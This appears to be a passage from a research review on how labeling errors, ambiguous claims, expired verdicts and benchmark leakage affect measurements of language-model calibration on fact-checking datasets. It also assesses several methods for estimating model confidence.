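| Model | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
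| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, beat the much more capable general model o1 on the original labels but fell behind it on the cleaned labels. Both models are old now, but bad labels lower the scores of stronger models even more, because a larger share of their apparent errors will be the annotators' errors.

The method probably exaggerates the change. It inspects a label only if one of the four models disagrees with it, so every correction moves a label toward a verdict that one of those models gave. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking for this reason, but o1 may well agree with GPT-4o more often than MiniCheck does. Wrong labels that all four models agreed with are still in the cleaned data.

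Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% figure, which counts wrong and ambiguous labels together, to the full datasets of the 14 benchmarks. A language model had filtered out about 42% of the original items as unverifiable or ambiguous before the search began.

NEI labels are harder to audit, because finding evidence later doesn't prove that an annotator made a mistake. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks up a claim in DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, and searches the web if that fails. Two people reviewed 150 FEVER claims that were labeled NEI but for which the system kept finding evidence, and judged whether the evidence was enough for a verdict. At least one of them said yes for over 70% of the claims. Agreement between them was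 only modest (kappa = 0.385), and the agreement figures imply that both said yes for a little under half.

This confirms that many of FEVER's NEI claims have a findable answer. It doesn't mean that 70%, or even half, of the NEI labels are wrong. Kolli and colleagues chose claims for which their system had already found something, and some of the evidence came from web pages that FEVER's annotators were not allowed to use.

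### Do professional fact-checkers agree?

Some benchmarks, such as LIAR, take their verdicts from professional fact-checkers, who don't always agree. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that both had checked only about one statement in ten. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) reports that they agreed on 49 of those 77 shared statements, or 64%. The abstract of an earlier draft of Lim's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives a kappa of 0.52. The two organizations agreed fairly often on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the range of "half true" and "mostly false". *FACTors* also summarizes a similar study of five Brazilian organizations during the 2022 election, which found agreement on 97 of 142 overlapping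 checks, or 68%.

A larger comparison suggests that most such disagreements are not about the facts. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, used software to match claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. Of 749 matches, 521 had the same rating and 228 did not. The researchers read through the 228:

- In 98 cases, Snopes had used one of its extra categories, such as "miscaptioned" or "satire".
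- In 59, the organizations had focused on different aspects of a claim. Both found that members of Congress had not raised their own pay by 21%, but PolitiFact rated the claim "mostly false" instead of "false" because their office budgets had gone up.
- In 57, the software had matched claims that were not really the same.
- In 13, Snopes had called a claim "unproven" and PolitiFact had called it false.
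- One was a real contradiction, over whether "anyone" in a column by the politician Ben Carson meant immigrants or all Americans.

One contradiction in 749 is a very low rate, but the verdicts were not fully independent. In at least one case, PolitiFact cited the Snopes article on the same claim.

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in verdicts on Donald Trump's statements as president. The *Washington Post* and PolitiFact agreed almost completely on whether a statement was false or misleading, but only moderately on how deceptive it was. They had little room to disagree on the first question, however, because the *Post*'s database contained only statements it had judged false or misleading, and the main comparison excluded those that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true.

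Agreement is lower when fact-checkers rate whole news articles. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, three professionals gave the same rating to 49.3% of articles, two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Their kappa was 0.38. An article can contain a dozen claims of varying accuracy, so raters have to decide which ones matter most.

Most claims that professionals check get a verdict from only one organization. The FACTors dataset contains about 114,000 distinct claims from 39 organizations, and only 2,977 of them (2.6%) appear to have been checked by more than one organization. Altuncu and colleagues do not report how often those verdicts agree. Calculating it would require care, because software matched the claims without a manual check and a classifier with 85% accuracy converted many of the verdicts to a common scale. If the classifier's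 errors are independent, it will convert both verdicts in a pair correctly only 72% of the time, so some of the measured disagreement would come from the classifier.

For calibration, it is therefore safer to use professional verdicts of plainly true or plainly false than the grades between them.

### What random errors do to a calibration test

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, so that a share p of the claims to which it gives confidence p are true. Annotators then flip a share e of the labels at random, marking true claims refuted and false claims supported. A true claim keeps its "supported" label with probability 1 − e, and a false one gains that label with probability e. The share of these claims labeled supported is

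p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p)

The error term is zero at p = 0.5 and largest at p = 0 and p = 1. The table shows what a perfectly calibrated model would seem to achieve at three error rates: the 1.8% from FEVER's own check, a round 5%, and the 6.7% that Seo and colleagues found.

| Model's (correct) confidence | Share labeled supported, e = 1.8% | e = 5% | e = 6.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
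| 90% | 88.6% | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| 70% | 69.3% | 68.0% | 67.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 14.0% | 15.4% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 5.9% | 7.6% |

Wrong labels move the measured share of true claims at each confidence level toward 50%, which makes a well-calibrated model look overconfident. The effect is larger for stronger models. If 5% of labels are flipped at random, a strong, perfectly calibrated model that gives every claim either 99% or 1% has an apparent calibration error of 4.9 points. The error is only 2 points for a weaker model that is also perfectly calibrated but gives every claim either 70% or 30%.

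The Brier score still ranks the two models correctly. The strong model's score rises from about 0.01 to 0.06, and the weak model's from 0.21 to 0.22. But a model now gets the lowest expected score on the noisy labels if it assigns a probability of 94.1% when the correct probability is 99%.

An analyst who knows the label error rate, e, can correct for it. If q is the share of claims labeled supported, the true share is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). With an e of 5%, for example, a labeled share of 94.1% corresponds to a true share of 99%. In practice nobody knows e precisely. If FEVER's error rate is between 0.5% and 4.5%, then among claims that a model correctly rates at 99%, the share labeled supported could be anywhere from 94.6% to 98.5%. So a four-point gap at the top of the scale is not good evidence that a model is overconfident.

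The formula requires the rate at which annotators confuse supported and refuted claims, which is lower than the overall labeling error rate. If an annotator labels a supported claim "not enough info", the claim is dropped from a true-or-false test rather than counted as false. Some of FEVER's four wrong verdicts may be mistakes of this kind.

Real labeling errors are also less symmetric than the formula assumes. Most of the corrections that Seo and colleagues made changed "not attributable" to "attributable", so annotators had rejected attributable statements more often than they had accepted unattributable ones. If a share p of claims is true, and annotators reject a share a of the true claims and accept a share b of the false ones, the share labeled supported is p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b. With a at 10% and b at 2%, claims that a model correctly rates 99% likely to be true would be labeled supported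 89.1% of the time, and claims it correctly rates 1% likely would be labeled supported 2.9% of the time. The model would seem badly overconfident about the likely claims and almost perfectly calibrated on the unlikely ones.

### When the model makes the same mistakes

Random labeling errors make a well-calibrated model look overconfident, but errors that the model shares with the annotators hide overconfidence. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to each of 1,000 claims, of which 940 are true. It is five points overconfident. If the other 60 claims repeat popular misconceptions and the annotators label 50 of them as supported, the labels will show 990 supported claims and the model will look perfectly calibrated.

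Labels and language models are likely to share errors because annotators often rely on the same sources that models are trained on. FEVER's annotators judged claims against Wikipedia, which is usually in a language model's training data. If a page gives the wrong year for a battle, annotators will probably label a claim with that year true, and the model will probably be confident in it. The risk is greater when another language model assigns the labels, since it may have learned the same mistakes from the same text.

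Agreement between annotators doesn't reveal these errors, however high it is, and neither does a search like Seo and colleagues', which inspects only the labels that models dispute. To find them, researchers would have to recheck a random sample of the undisputed labels, preferably against sources that neither the annotators nor the model relied on. A few hundred claims would be enough for a rough estimate of how common the errors are, but FEVER's check of 227 claims shows that the margin of error would be wide.

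### Claims that never reach the test

Benchmark designers keep label error rates down partly by discarding difficult cases. FEVER leaves out claims that annotators flagged as vague, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered", and AVeriTeC leaves out claims that annotators kept disagreeing about. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) say in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* that benchmark designers systematically exclude ambiguous examples.

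Benchmark designers can safely drop a claim that has no clear meaning, because no confidence in it could be right or wrong, but dropping clear claims because people dispute the evidence makes calibration harder to measure where it matters most. A sensible model often gives such claims 40% or 60%, and a reader can't guess from the wording whether they are true. If a test starts with 200 claims that a model rates at 60% and the designers discard 150, chance alone can move the share of true claims among the remaining 50 by about seven points either way, compared with three and a half points for the full 200.

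The claims left in the test may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a model gives each of 200 claims a 60% chance of being true, and 120 of them are true. If annotators settle 90% of the true claims but only half of the false ones, and the rest are dropped, 108 true claims and 40 false ones remain. That makes 73% of them true, so the well-calibrated model looks 13 points underconfident. FEVER's cautious rule for refuting claims could have this effect, because a test that drops NEI claims loses false ones such as "Shakira is Canadian".

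Discarding disputed claims, like dropping NEI claims, leaves mostly claims near the two ends of the scale, where label errors do the most damage.

### Keeping the votes

Some researchers would keep disputed claims and give them soft labels, which record how the annotators voted. If three of five annotators mark a claim supported, its label is 60% supported instead of "supported". *AmbiFC* (Glockner and colleagues, 2024) uses soft labels for fact-checking, keeping several annotators' verdicts on ambiguous claims and training models to predict how the verdicts divide.

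Labeling an article with its most common rating hides how much the raters disagreed. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) had six professional fact-checkers rate each news article as "true", "false or misleading", or "impossible to determine", and used the most common rating as the label. A 6–0 vote and a 3–2–1 vote can therefore produce the same label.

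Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained small classifiers on both kinds of label for three tasks. They used KL divergence to measure how far each classifier's probabilities were from the annotators' votes. Soft labels reduced the divergence by 32% for ambiguous images, 16% for ratings of politeness and 13% for natural language inference, the task closest to fact-checking. The paper gives 32% as the average, but these three figures average about 20%. On the inference task, which had 100 votes per example, soft labels also raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3%. They argue that when people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their votes is the ground truth rather than a noisy estimate of it.

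Baan and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue for comparing a model's probabilities with the spread of human judgments on each example, rather than with the majority label. Suppose 60% of people would call each of 100 claims supported. With enough annotators, the majority label is "supported" for all 100. Measured against those labels, a model that gives each claim 60%, in line with human opinion, looks 40 points underconfident, while a model that gives each one 100% looks perfectly calibrated.

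Majority labels distort the measurement of calibration. Suppose that for each of 100 claims, 60% of annotators would choose "supported". With many annotators per claim, a majority vote would label nearly all 100 as supported, and a model that gives each claim a 60% chance of being true would look underconfident. If one randomly chosen annotator labels each claim instead, about 60 will be labeled supported, and the same model will look calibrated. The problem is therefore smaller in FEVER, where most claims have only one annotator.

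A system calibrated to these labels will be calibrated to what annotators say, and a split vote is not a probability that the claim is true. Liu and colleagues give an example in which it is March and a couple plan to marry "next December". Nine people judged whether it followed that the wedding would be next year. Three said it did, four said the text contradicted it, and two said neither. All nine said it followed when the researchers changed the text to "December next year", and all nine said it was a contradiction when the text was changed to "the coming December". The original vote split because people read the phrase in two ways, and the answer was certain on either reading.

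Removing the ambiguity from the ambiguous examples in one dataset raised annotator agreement (kappa) from 0.12 to 0.67, so much of the disagreement was about what the sentences meant. A fact-checking benchmark could likewise rewrite an ambiguous claim as two clear claims and label each one.

Every annotator may accept evidence that leaves some doubt, so even a unanimous vote doesn't give the probability that a claim is true. If most people believe a myth, the soft label will favor the myth. Small panels also add noise, since a 3–2 vote is compatible with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of all annotators voting with the three.

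The votes are still worth keeping because they let researchers report calibration separately for unanimous and disputed claims and identify claims that need clearer wording or more evidence. The argument for treating votes as the target is much stronger for tasks such as rating politeness, where there may be no fact beyond what people think.

### Verdicts that expire

A label that was right when an annotator assigned it can be wrong by the time someone uses it. Lee and colleagues describe a claim that the rapper DMX had received a Covid-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Snopes rated it "unproven" on April 9, 2021, and PolitiFact rated it false three days later. Both ratings may have been justified when they were published, but a dataset built from Snopes would give the claim the equivalent of an NEI label, even though a later reader could confidently reject it.

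Some of FEVER's 2017 verdicts are now out of date too, such as the one on China's population. If 3% of its supported and refuted labels should now be reversed, the average effect is the same as that of a 3% labeling error rate. A model that is right 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence would appear to be right 96.1% of the time. Unlike random errors, outdated labels are concentrated in a few subjects, such as populations and people's current jobs, and they penalize models with newer information more than models with older information.

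Adding a date to a claim mostly solves the problem of its label going out of date. For example, a model can be confident today about which of India's neighbors had the largest population in June 2017. AVeriTeC records when each claim appeared, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues saved copies of the evidence pages in the Internet Archive, so later checkers can see the same evidence the annotators used.

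Rating standards can also change while the facts stay the same. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, describes rating a claim as an editorial method, not a scientific one, and says that editors' judgment may gradually shift. A "mostly false" rating from 2010 may therefore not mean quite the same as one from 2020.

### Labels that leak into training data

Benchmark labels are public, and so are the fact-checkers' articles that many of them are based on. Both may be in a language model's training data. The model can then give the right verdict with high confidence because it has memorized the answer, and its calibration on those claims will be weak evidence of how it handles new ones.

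The more of a benchmark's verdicts a model has memorized, the better calibrated it looks. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 claims, and the verdicts for 300 of them were in a model's training data. On those 300, the model is 99% confident and right 99% of the time. On the other 700, it is 80% confident and right 70% of the time. Its calibration error is 7 points on the whole benchmark but would be 10 on new claims.

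Schlichtkrull and colleagues split AVeriTeC by date to try to keep models from being tested on claims they had read about in training. The development claims end on October 31, 2020, and the original test claims run from then until December 22, 2021. The split works only for models whose training data stopped before the test period, and current models' training data extend well beyond 2021.

Models that search the web may also find the answer in the article where a fact-checker debunked the claim. Even AVeriTeC's annotators, who could not use the original fact-checking article, took about 6% of their answers in the development set from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organization had already covered the same claim.

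Some of this is legitimate, because a model trained on a good debunking should be confident that the claim is false. But far more has been written about benchmark claims than about most claims a model makes. Researchers can estimate the effect by comparing calibration on claims from before and after a model's training cutoff, provided that the two groups are similar in subject and difficulty. They can also rewrite old claims so that some become false, since a model that has only memorized the verdict will tend to repeat it.

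Leakage also makes label errors harder to find. A model that has memorized a benchmark's labels has memorized the wrong ones too, so it will reproduce them with high confidence. Searching for errors by looking for labels that differ from models' answers will then miss these mistakes.

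## Does model confidence follow the verdicts and the difficulty of checking?

Even with reliable labels, an experiment on confidence can test whether the model gives higher confidence to true claims or, separately, whether it becomes less sure when nobody could assess the claim. A model might rightly give a very low probability to "Victor Hugo was born in China" and still be 95% sure of "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator is meant.

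If 85% of a benchmark's claims are false, a model with no other information should give each claim a 15% probability of being true, which makes it 85% confident in a verdict of "false". The right probability for a claim that nobody can assess is therefore not always 50%, but the model's confidence should be the same for all such claims.

### Asking the model for a number

Duesterwald, Arora and Cardie (2025), in *CornellNLP at CheckThat! 2025*, had GPT-4o mini label 100 claims about numbers as true, false or conflicting, and rate its confidence in each label from 1 to 5. The average F1 score across the labels was 0.411 for all the claims and 0.524 for those rated 5. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of a correct label by about 1.4. If the ratings were unrelated to correctness, a relationship at least that strong would turn up by chance about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence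 that higher ratings go with better answers. The result can't show whether the model is calibrated, because a rating of 4 doesn't stand for any particular probability.

The certainty-and-consistency measure from Wang and colleagues ranges from 0 to 1, so its calibration can be tested. On 187 claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims that experts wrote from research abstracts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence had a calibration error of 23.5 points. The certainty-and-consistency measure reduced this to 12.9.

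The combination may not be the reason for the lower error, however. The consistency of the model's explanations had an error of only 10.6 points by itself. Across the paper's 15 pairings of a model with a dataset, the combined measure always beat stated confidence, but it had the lowest error of the four measures in only five pairings, while consistency alone had the lowest in nine. These results don't fit the claim in the paper's summary that the combination is best in nearly all settings.

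Differences of two or three points mean little here in any case. The paper sorts claims into 15 bins. If 187 claims were spread evenly, each bin would hold about 12, and chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an error of about 9 points. (The figure is smaller if the claims bunch together in a few bins.)

A measure can also achieve a lower calibration error just by giving lower numbers. When a model is badly overconfident, subtracting 15 points from every confidence score reduces the error but doesn't help a reader decide which verdicts to distrust. The combined measure probably does more than this, since Wang and colleagues found that it also separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, except for GPT-4o on SciFact.

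In the same experiment, all five models' stated confidence was 3 to 20 points further off on HoVer claims that need four articles than on SciFact claims. This may be because confidence doesn't fall enough when claims take more work to check, but the two datasets also differ in subject, wording and source, and the test included no HoVer claims that need fewer articles for comparison. It also left out SciFact's NEI claims, so it can't show what happens to confidence when the evidence neither supports nor refutes a claim.

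### Comparing how likely the wording is

Srey and colleagues estimate the probability that a claim is true without asking the model for a judgment. They give the model a prompt that introduces a true statement, measure the likelihood it assigns to the claim's wording, and repeat this with a prompt that introduces a false statement. By Bayes' rule, the final odds that the claim is true are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the first likelihood to the second.

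Suppose the wording is three times as likely after the "true" prompt. If half of all claims are true, this claim gets odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% probability of being true. If only 15% are true, as in AVerImaTeC, the probability is about 35%.

The method's advantage is that many errors cancel out. A model may assign a claim a low likelihood just because it contains a rare name, but the name is equally rare after both prompts. Srey and colleagues prove that the limit on the calibration error gets tighter as the errors in the two likelihoods become more correlated, provided that the errors are similar in size and the starting odds are right.

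They tested 12 pairs of open models, each pair consisting of a base model and a version tuned to follow instructions, on 48,680 short true or false statements in eight languages. The average calibration error was 0.115, the lowest of the ten methods compared, and the average AUROC was 0.689. A version of P(True) had almost the same AUROC, 0.694, but a calibration error of 0.206. The results by language need a more careful reading:

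| Language | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 | 0.778 | 0.231 |
| German | 0.121 | 0.708 | 0.240 |
| Thai | 0.064 | 0.601 | 0.246 |
| Hindi | 0.060 | 0.581 | 0.248 |

Calibration looks best in Hindi, where the models were worst at telling true statements from false ones. The Brier score there is almost the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would give.

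Part of this comes from the formula. Srey and colleagues divide the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by the claim's length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. For an eight-token claim, a ratio of 3 gives a confidence of 53% instead of 75%. The division keeps long claims from getting extreme values, but it also pushes confidence toward 50%, which produces little calibration error on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims.

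When Srey and colleagues changed the share of true statements but kept assuming it was half, the calibration error rose to as much as 0.4. Using the correct share lowered the error to as little as 0.04 and did not change the AUROC.

### Reading confidence from activations

Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, compared probes with other ways of estimating the confidence of eight open models, all now old. They took true statements from a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia and made a false version of each by replacing its object with another of the same type. For example, "Victor Hugo was born in France" became "Victor Hugo was born in China". They trained the probes on about 54,000 statements and tested every method on another 13,600.

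The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.5 for guessing on a balanced set and 1 for a perfect ranking. The probes scored highest, mostly between 0.87 and 0.96. Every other method scored at least 0.1 below the probe for the same model, except stated confidence from one small Mistral model, which came close to the probe's score.

The probes had an advantage because they had been trained on thousands of labeled statements of the same kind as those in the test. On true and false statements made from a different set of questions, they scored between 0.59 and 0.81, a drop of 0.15 to 0.31. The probes trained on English did work on French and, less consistently, on Polish. Rewording a statement without changing its meaning often had little effect on the score a probe gave it, but for many facts the effect was large.

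These results show that activations carry information about truth, but not that they are calibrated, since the measure depends only on how the statements rank. The falsehoods people circulate tend to be plausible, so those produced by a random swap may be easier to spot.

A probe trained only on true and false statements also can't show whether the model recognizes a statement it has no way of judging. Given a sentence about an invented town, the probe still returns a number, and 50% might mean that the activations contain conflicting signs of truth or none. A three-way probe, also trained on statements whose truth the model could not know, can in principle separate these cases. But if all the extra statements mention invented towns, the probe may learn to detect unfamiliar names, much as the scientific models that Qiu and colleagues trained learned to detect a placeholder.

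### Counting definite answers as confidence

In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on real claims. They gave nine models, from Llama 2 to OpenAI's o1-preview, 5,000 claims in 47 languages that 174 fact-checking organizations had rated plainly true or plainly false. Most prompts were ones an ordinary user might write, such as "Is this true?" in the language of the claim. Annotators sorted the free-form replies into "true", "false" and "other".

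Qazi and colleagues' main finding is that smaller models were more confident and less accurate. The smallest Llama model gave a definite verdict on up to 88% of claims, and about 60% of those verdicts were right. GPT-4o was right in up to 89% of its definite verdicts but sometimes gave one on fewer than 40% of claims. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves and skilled people underrate themselves.

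The part about small models holds up fairly well. A program that always answered "false" would have been right on 59% of the claims, so the small Llama model's definite verdicts were worth little. If "this is false" conveys anything close to certainty, the model was badly overconfident.

The claim that large models underestimate themselves does not follow from these results. "Confidence" in this study is the share of claims that got a definite verdict, and a reply of "probably false" counted as no verdict. A model could be rightly 90% sure about 40% of the claims and rightly 50% sure about the rest. If it gave definite verdicts only on the first group, it would get 90% of them right, and the study's comparison would show it underestimating itself by 50 points even though it is perfectly calibrated. The nine models don't all fit the pattern either, because o1-preview gave definite verdicts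 on 72% of claims and was right on 84% of those.

A comparison between regions comes closer to testing difficulty. Qazi and colleagues drew 1,000 claims about richer countries (the "Global North") and 1,000 about poorer ones (the "Global South"), each half true and half false. Most of the larger models gave 22% to 28% fewer definite verdicts on the claims about poorer countries, so they held back where they probably knew less. Even so, five of the nine models, including o1-preview, were 6% to 12% less accurate on these claims when they did give a verdict. The cause is unclear because the two sets also differ in topic and language.

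### When nobody could assess the claim

None of these experiments includes claims that people had judged impossible to assess. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) introduced the LIAR-New dataset to test how a model handles such claims. It contains 1,957 claims that PolitiFact checked between late September 2021 and November 2022, after the period that most of GPT-4's training data covers.

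Three annotators rated whether someone could assess each claim from its wording alone. "Possible" meant that the claim was clear, or that the missing context made little difference. "Hard" meant that important context was missing but a checker might work it out, as with "Senator X is against the $15 million cut". "Impossible" meant that a checker could not work out the missing context, as with a claim about an unnamed senator, or that the text made no claim at all. In total, 927 claims were rated possible, 581 hard and 449 impossible.

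These ratings are not very reliable. In a first attempt with only two categories, two annotators disagreed on 72 of 200 claims. In the final version, one annotator chose "possible" and another chose "impossible" for 342 of the 1,957 claims, and the annotators settled these disagreements by reconsidering and discussing the claims.

Pelrine and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for a 0 (false) or a 1 (true). They noticed that it sometimes replied "0.5" anyway, so they wrote a second prompt that told it to answer 0.5 if it was uncertain or lacked the context to know what the claim referred to. The table gives the results of both prompts. (The experiments left out 27 claims from September 2021, so the shares are slightly approximate.)

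| Annotators' rating | Claims | Answered "0.5" | Share | Accuracy when told to choose 0 or 1 | Accuracy on claims it still answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 927 | 248 | 27% | 91.0% | 94.4% |
| Hard | 581 | 352 | 61% | 74.0% | 86.5% |
| Impossible | 449 | 306 | 68% | 71.0% | 91.4% |
| All | 1,957 | 906 | 46% | 81.2% | 92.3% |

GPT-4 answered "0.5" more often when the claim lacked context. If that answer is treated as a warning that a claim is impossible to assess, it separates impossible claims from possible ones with an AUROC of about 0.71, well above chance. But GPT-4 still gave a verdict on nearly a third of the impossible claims, and it hardly distinguished them from the hard ones.

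The rise in accuracy to 92.3% is less impressive given that about 85% of the claims in LIAR-New are false under the usual split, which counts "half true" and above as true. Always answering "false" would beat the 81.2% that GPT-4 scored when it had to choose. The 91.4% on impossible claims is odd, since by definition nobody should be able to assess them. GPT-4's answers may have relied on the tone of a claim, or on the fact that dubious claims are the ones people check. RoBERTa, a small classifier trained on the older LIAR claims, got 83.6% of the impossible claims right and only 79.4% of the possible ones, so a system can do well on impossible claims without identifying what they refer to.

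The instruction also gave GPT-4 two reasons to answer 0.5: being uncertain and lacking context. Many of the 248 possible claims that got this answer may concern events after its training data ended. For those, 0.5 would be sensible even though the claims are clear, because GPT-4 would lack the information to judge them. Since only 15% of the claims are true, 0.5 would be a poor probability estimate, though it makes sense as a refusal.

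In another version of the experiment, GPT-4 scored each claim from 0 to 100, which is closer to stating a confidence. Removing the claims it scored between 49 and 51 raised its accuracy from 71.3% to 81.1%, so it was more likely to be wrong about the claims it scored near the middle. The same step barely changed RoBERTa's accuracy in any of the three groups. But GPT-4's raw scores were not probabilities. On the original LIAR claims, the best cutoff between true and false was 71, not 50. After Pelrine and colleagues refitted the scores to the labels, the calibration error was 5.9 points.

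The wording of a request, its language and the version of the model all changed the results. GPT-4 declined once when asked to score the English claims. It declined 107 times on French translations of the same claims, including 62 times on impossible claims and 30 on hard ones. The March 2023 release of GPT-4 got 66.5% of true-or-false verdicts right on LIAR, and the June release got 56.0% with the same prompt. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these 2023 figures are not estimates for current models.

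### When the evidence is missing or misleading

A clear claim can still be impossible to settle from the available evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this with 65 "not enough info" (NEI) claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0. They recorded verdicts, not probabilities, so an NEI verdict has to serve as a proxy for low confidence.

In one condition, the system could search only a tiny collection of sentences that annotators had marked for the supported and refuted claims. It correctly answered NEI for 49 of the 65 NEI claims, but its accuracy depended on whether the collection covered the subject. It got 38 of 39 right when the collection held nothing on the subject, but only 11 of 26 when the collection held sentences that were about a closely related claim and didn't settle the one being checked.

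When Pavlíček and colleagues let the same system search all of Wikipedia, correct NEI verdicts fell from 24 to 6 of 34 on FEVER and from 25 to 8 of 31 on FEVER 2.0. Nearly all the new errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". Accuracy on claims that had evidence hardly changed.

More text may have made the model overconfident, but some of those verdicts may also be right, since the study by Kolli and colleagues suggests that many of FEVER's NEI claims have a findable answer. Someone would have to read the passages behind each of these verdicts to tell overconfidence from better searching.

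Verdicts can also change between runs. The researchers repeated the full-Wikipedia run and a similar run that checked 100 AVeriTeC claims against archived web pages, and 32 of the 293 verdicts changed. This happened even though the judging model had received identical requests for all but one claim and its settings should have removed randomness. A verdict that would reverse on a second run can't reflect much confidence, but it looks firm when a study records only one verdict per claim.

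A model's verdict can also contradict its reasoning. One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that refutes this claim and correctly explained why, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A confidence score read from that entry would measure confidence in a verdict entered by mistake.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, measured how stated confidence itself responds to evidence. They compared models with a simple standard from Bayesian reasoning: evidence for a hypothesis should raise its probability, evidence against it should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it alone. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of passages attached. These are the results for science questions:

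| Passage attached | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct evidence | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct evidence plus sentences that contradict it | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| False evidence | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant text | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

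Both models followed the rule for supporting evidence. But irrelevant text lowered their confidence, by 14 points for GPT-3.5, when it should have had no effect. Adding contradictory sentences to the correct evidence barely changed their confidence, although a reader who saw both might well become less sure.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models don't consistently follow Bayesian principles. Their design can't quite establish this, because Bayes' rule concerns one fixed hypothesis and the models were free to change their answers. In the paper's illustration, a question about cells comes with a passage about a flat tire, and the model answers "tire" with 10% confidence, which is sensibly low for such a bad answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy also fell by 14 points with irrelevant text, so its lower confidence in its answers was justified. False evidence is more worrying, because it cut GPT-3.5's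 accuracy by about 10 points but its confidence by only 2.

Fact-checking benchmarks would suit this experiment better because the wording of a claim stays the same when the evidence changes. Researchers could then directly test whether an irrelevant passage changes the probability a model assigns to the same claim.

### Accurate models leave few errors to study

All of these measurements become harder as models improve. If a model judges 1,000 claims and disagrees with the labels on 20, its true rate of disagreement could be from about 1.2% to 3.1%. An AUROC of 0.80 for separating the model's right verdicts from its wrong ones could be off by about 0.1 in either direction, because every comparison involves one of the same 20 errors. If researchers split the claims into five levels of difficulty, each level has about four errors, too few to assess calibration.

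Many of the 20 may also be labeling errors, because at the 1.8% error rate from FEVER's own check, about 18 of the 1,000 labels would be wrong.

Wang and colleagues also warn in their appendix that a model can easily achieve low calibration error at this level by assigning 98% confidence to every verdict. Small groups of errors can mislead in older experiments too. Pelrine and colleagues' figure of 91.4% for impossible claims is based on about 143 answers, about 12 of them wrong.

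Picking harder claims helps only if researchers pick them without looking at the tested model's answers. If they keep the 20 claims the model got wrong and 80 of those it got right, its accuracy drops to 80%, and a model that was correctly 98% confident will look 18 points overconfident. Using many more claims avoids this problem. At an error rate of 2%, researchers need about 10,000 claims to get 200 errors, and someone would need to recheck the labels on those 200.

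### Which designs answer which question

The experiments differ in what they can show, whatever their results:

| Experiment | What stands for confidence | Does confidence predict the verdict? | Does it fall when nobody can assess the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duesterwald and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | Tests ranking only, on 100 claims | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Number from 0 to 1 | Tests ranking and calibration, on small samples | Not tested; NEI claims left out |
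| Srey and colleagues | Probability from likelihoods | Tests both, on short and simple statements | Not tested |
| Mahaut and colleagues | Several, including probe scores | Tests ranking only | Not tested |
| Qazi and colleagues | Share of definite verdicts | Seems to, but has no probabilities | Hints at it, by comparing regions |
| Pelrine and colleagues | "0.5" answers; scores from 0 to 100 | Tests both, using the scores | Tests it directly, but "0.5" can also mean ignorance |
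| Pavlíček and colleagues | NEI verdicts | Not tested | Tests missing evidence, with uncertain NEI labels |
| Kim and colleagues | Stated probability | Tests calibration, for answers to questions | Seems to, but the answer can change with the evidence |

Yang tested a system that could answer "uncertain," but nobody had independently rated whether the 95 claims in the test could be settled. The less direct entries in the last column have the same weakness.

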